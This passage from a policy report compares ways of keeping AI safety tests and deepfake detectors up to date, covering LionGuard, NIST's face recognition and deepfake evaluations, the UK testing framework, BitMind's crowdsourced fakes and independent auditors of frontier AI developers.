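GovTech built LionGuard in-house, but it still depends on OpenAI's embedding model. If OpenAI changes or withdraws that model, GovTech will have to retrain and retest LionGuard. When the team tried five other embedding models, the best reached an F1 of only 64.2% on the Singlish test. A better replacement may exist by now, and GovTech would be wise to have one ready.

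### NIST's tests of face recognition and deepfake detection

NIST has run a continuing test of face recognition software since 2017. A developer sends in a program, and NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs the developer can't see, and publishes the error rates. The developer can enter a new version about four months later. Entry is free and the testing is publicly funded, but developers pay for their own improvements.

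The pandemic showed why this design lasts. In July 2020, *Face recognition accuracy with masks using pre-COVID-19 algorithms*, by Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, tested 89 programs that NIST already had on photographs with digital masks drawn over the faces. The best programs failed to match about 0.3% of unmasked faces to the right person, and about 5% of masked faces. Many otherwise good programs failed on 20% to 50% of masked faces. By the end of November, NIST had tested another 65 programs that developers had submitted since mid-March, and some were among the most accurate on masked faces.

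NIST could do this quickly because it had kept the old programs. An agency that subscribes to an online detector often can't run last year's version on new material, because the vendor has replaced it.

A shared test can outlast any one tool because its organizers can update the material. They can add fakes from a new generator, keep some old ones for comparison, and accept programs from companies that didn't exist when the test began. A developer whose tool does badly has a reason to improve it, even if no agency has paid for an update.

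Sharing a test also saves work. The sample contract in the previous section requires an agency to find 1,600 new fakes a year, so 20 agencies with the same contract would need 32,000. A shared test with 8,000 would take a quarter of the work and be five times as large as any one agency's test. Each agency would still need its own small test on the kinds of fake it receives.

Developers can exploit an always-open test by entering it repeatedly. Suppose a company enters ten versions of a detector, each with a true recall of 75%, and the test has only 100 fakes. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best score will average about 82% by luck. Limiting the company to three entries reduces this to about 79%, and using 10,000 fakes reduces the best of ten to below 76%. NIST's waiting period is therefore useful, although it also delays the evaluation of real improvements.

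NIST has been planning something similar for deepfakes. In a 2024 presentation, it described recurring evaluations with updated data, and reports comparing results from year to year. In its trial of two detectors, one did badly on newer generators and the other did well.

NIST's *GenAI* describes the 2026 evaluation, which starts with realistic AI-generated pictures of people who don't exist. The organizers swap faces or bodies, change the surroundings, and make alterations designed to fool detectors but still look realistic to people. They then use face verification software to check that the results resemble those of the methods used in real fakes.

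Using invented people avoids making fakes of anyone who hasn't agreed to it. However, the starting picture is itself AI-generated, so a detector might flag a face-swapped image because of traces left by the original generator, without detecting the swap. Such a detector could fail on a criminal's face swap made from a real photograph. The test also needs plenty of genuine photographs to measure false alarms.

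NIST also plans to release datasets, which helps researchers but lets developers train on them. It could release each dataset only after using it in an evaluation, and keep the next one private. Even then, the evaluation, like DARPA's AI FORCE contests, wouldn't update the detectors that agencies already have.

### The UK's deepfake testing framework

The Home Office announced in February 2026 that it would work with Microsoft, other technology companies and academics to develop a framework for testing deepfake detectors. It planned to test leading detectors on threats such as sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation, and to use the framework to set expectations for industry. The work follows its earlier Deepfake Detection Challenge.

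The test's link to industry could make it more powerful than one that only produces a ranking. If platforms have to meet a standard on recent fakes, they have a reason to update their detectors whether or not the government buys one. But if the standard uses a fixed set of fakes from 2026, companies could keep meeting it while their detectors go out of date. The Home Office should also limit the influence of companies that help design the test and sell products it may cover.

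The February announcement described a plan and included no measured results. It is evidence that the Home Office recognized the need for regular testing, but not that the framework keeps any detector up to date.

### Paying outsiders for fresh fakes

A team that updates a detector needs a steady supply of new fakes, and it may be cheaper to pay outsiders for them than to collect them itself. BitMind, the company behind *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, does this through Bittensor, a network that pays its participants in cryptocurrency. The system works as follows:

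1. Automated checkers send prompts to participants who run AI generators.
2. The participants return images or videos, and the checkers verify that these match the prompt and carry valid provenance data.
3. Other participants submit detectors, which compete on a mixture of new fakes, public datasets and private test material.
4. The best detector in each round wins the whole reward. People who supplied fakes earn extra if their fakes fooled the current detectors.
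5. BitMind adapts the winning design and releases it as a product.

The extra payment gives suppliers a reason to try new generators as soon as they come out. The checkers refresh the test material about every four hours.

The competition scores each detector with this formula:

score = (M^1.2 × B^1.8)^(1/3)

M measures how well the detector separates real files from fakes, and B measures how closely its stated probabilities match the truth. Both run from 0 to 1. A detector with M = 0.9 and B = 0.5 scores 0.63, while one with M = 0.8 and B = 0.8 scores 0.80. Developers therefore can't win just by separating fakes well if their detector is badly overconfident.

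BitMind tested three successive versions of its image and video detectors on the same recent material:

| Version | AUC on images | AUC on videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| January 2026 | 89.1% | 90.4% |
| April 2026 | 90.2% | 93.6% |

These gains, of 6.0 points for images and 7.2 for videos, are good evidence that the updates helped. The later versions had an advantage because they had trained on fakes from the same families of generators as the test, and the November version had not. The comparison therefore fairly measures what an update is worth to a customer, but it doesn't show how the detectors handle unfamiliar fakes. The designs also changed between versions, so newer training data may not explain all of the gains.

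BitMind also ran the April version on fakes that participants made more than two months later. It detected 92.3% of about 16,000 images and 80.0% of about 17,000 videos, with no clear decline over the three weeks of material. On this evidence, the April version would stay useful for at least ten weeks to a customer who wants 75% recall. But the material contained no real files, so the test could not measure false alarms.

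False alarms are a serious weakness. When BitMind limited them to 1%, the April version caught only 58% of fake images and 24% of fake videos among deepfakes that people had shared on social media in 2024. An independent audit that included BitMind's detector also found low recall. BitMind discloses these failures, but it built the system, sells the detector and chose the tests, so buyers should want more outside evidence.

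According to the paper, each version's training data are also "days, not years" behind the newest generators. This may be true on the day of release, but the versions came out two to three months apart, so customers' detectors were updated far less often than the test material, which changes every four hours. The April version was still in service when the paper came out in July.

An agency could still learn from the collection method. In ten weeks, 78 participants supplied the 50,399 images that BitMind released, about 30 times as many fakes as the sample contract requires in a year. The agency would have to collect its test fakes separately, because vendors can train on anything public. The method would also miss some important material, because criminals with private generators have no reason to take part and no agency could pay the public to produce child abuse images.

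### Outside auditors and who pays them

Six US companies have until 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made these commitments to the White House voluntarily. The minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check.

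Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July, that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first such law in any US state. Annual audits could check whether a company follows its safety procedures, but AI changes too much in a year for audits to replace testing each new model.

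Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue for certified private evaluators in Britain. AISI would help set the requirements for government work, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that met them. Departments could then choose from a list of suppliers, which might save them from assessing each firm from scratch. Certification could also help the firms win private customers, whose fees would pay for staff and new tests between government contracts.

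Private firms could also test more models than AISI can alone, and AISI's staff could concentrate on work that needs secret information. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that government institutes may have national security information that AI companies lack. Without it, a private auditor probably couldn't judge some risks as well as a government institute could.

The main objection to outside auditors is that the audited company usually chooses and pays them. An auditor who reports serious problems may lose the client to a less strict rival. Certification helps exclude incompetent firms but doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient.

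There is good experimental evidence from pollution auditing that the incentive matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied audits in the Indian state of Gujarat over two years. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were often higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to check some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

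A government could do something similar for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, a public body would assign each one a certified auditor, and a team such as AISI would repeat a sample of the tests. The effect might be smaller than in Gujarat, because pollution is much easier to measure twice than the danger of an AI model. But random assignment and central payment would remove an auditor's main reason to please the client.

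Auditors also need access, which payment rules don't guarantee. They may be unable to publish what they see, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic showed. Companies legitimately worry that an outsider with access to a model could leak it or have it stolen. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* argues for common rules on secure access so that security doesn't become a barrier to outside testing. Certified auditors could work under such rules, but they would also need the right to publish a finding that a client dislikes.

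The table compares these arrangements. The "Measured" column lists published results, and the "Promised" column lists plans and claims without published results.

| Arrangement | Refresh interval | Independence | Cost | Main weakness | Measured | Promised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | No fixed interval; five months for its hardest network | Public body, but companies control access | £66 million a year | No legal right to test models | More than 30 models tested | Continued building of harder tests |
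| LionGuard | About a year between main versions | GovTech builds and tests it | Staff and OpenAI's fees | Depends on OpenAI's embedding model | F1 on Singlish of 88.1%, compared with 58.4% | Continuous monitoring and retraining |
| NIST face recognition test | Rolling entries, about four months apart | NIST keeps the photos and runs the software | Public money, free entry | Doesn't update tools already in use | Effect of masks on old and new programs | Further rounds |
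| NIST deepfake evaluation | Recurring | NIST makes the test images | Public money | Starts from AI-generated people | One of two trial detectors did badly on newer generators | Year-to-year comparisons |
| UK deepfake framework | None given in the announcement | Government works with technology companies | None given in the announcement | Companies may influence a test of their own products | None | Tests on real threats and expectations for industry |
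| BitMind's paid fakes | Four hours for test material, two to three months for detectors | Company tests its own product | Cryptocurrency rewards | Low recall when false alarms must be rare | AUC up 6.0 points on images and 7.2 on videos | Training data only days old |
| Outside auditors | Yearly in Illinois | Client usually chooses and pays | Developers' fees | Auditor may want to please the client | None yet under either scheme | White House auditors by 31 December 2026, Illinois audits from 2028 |
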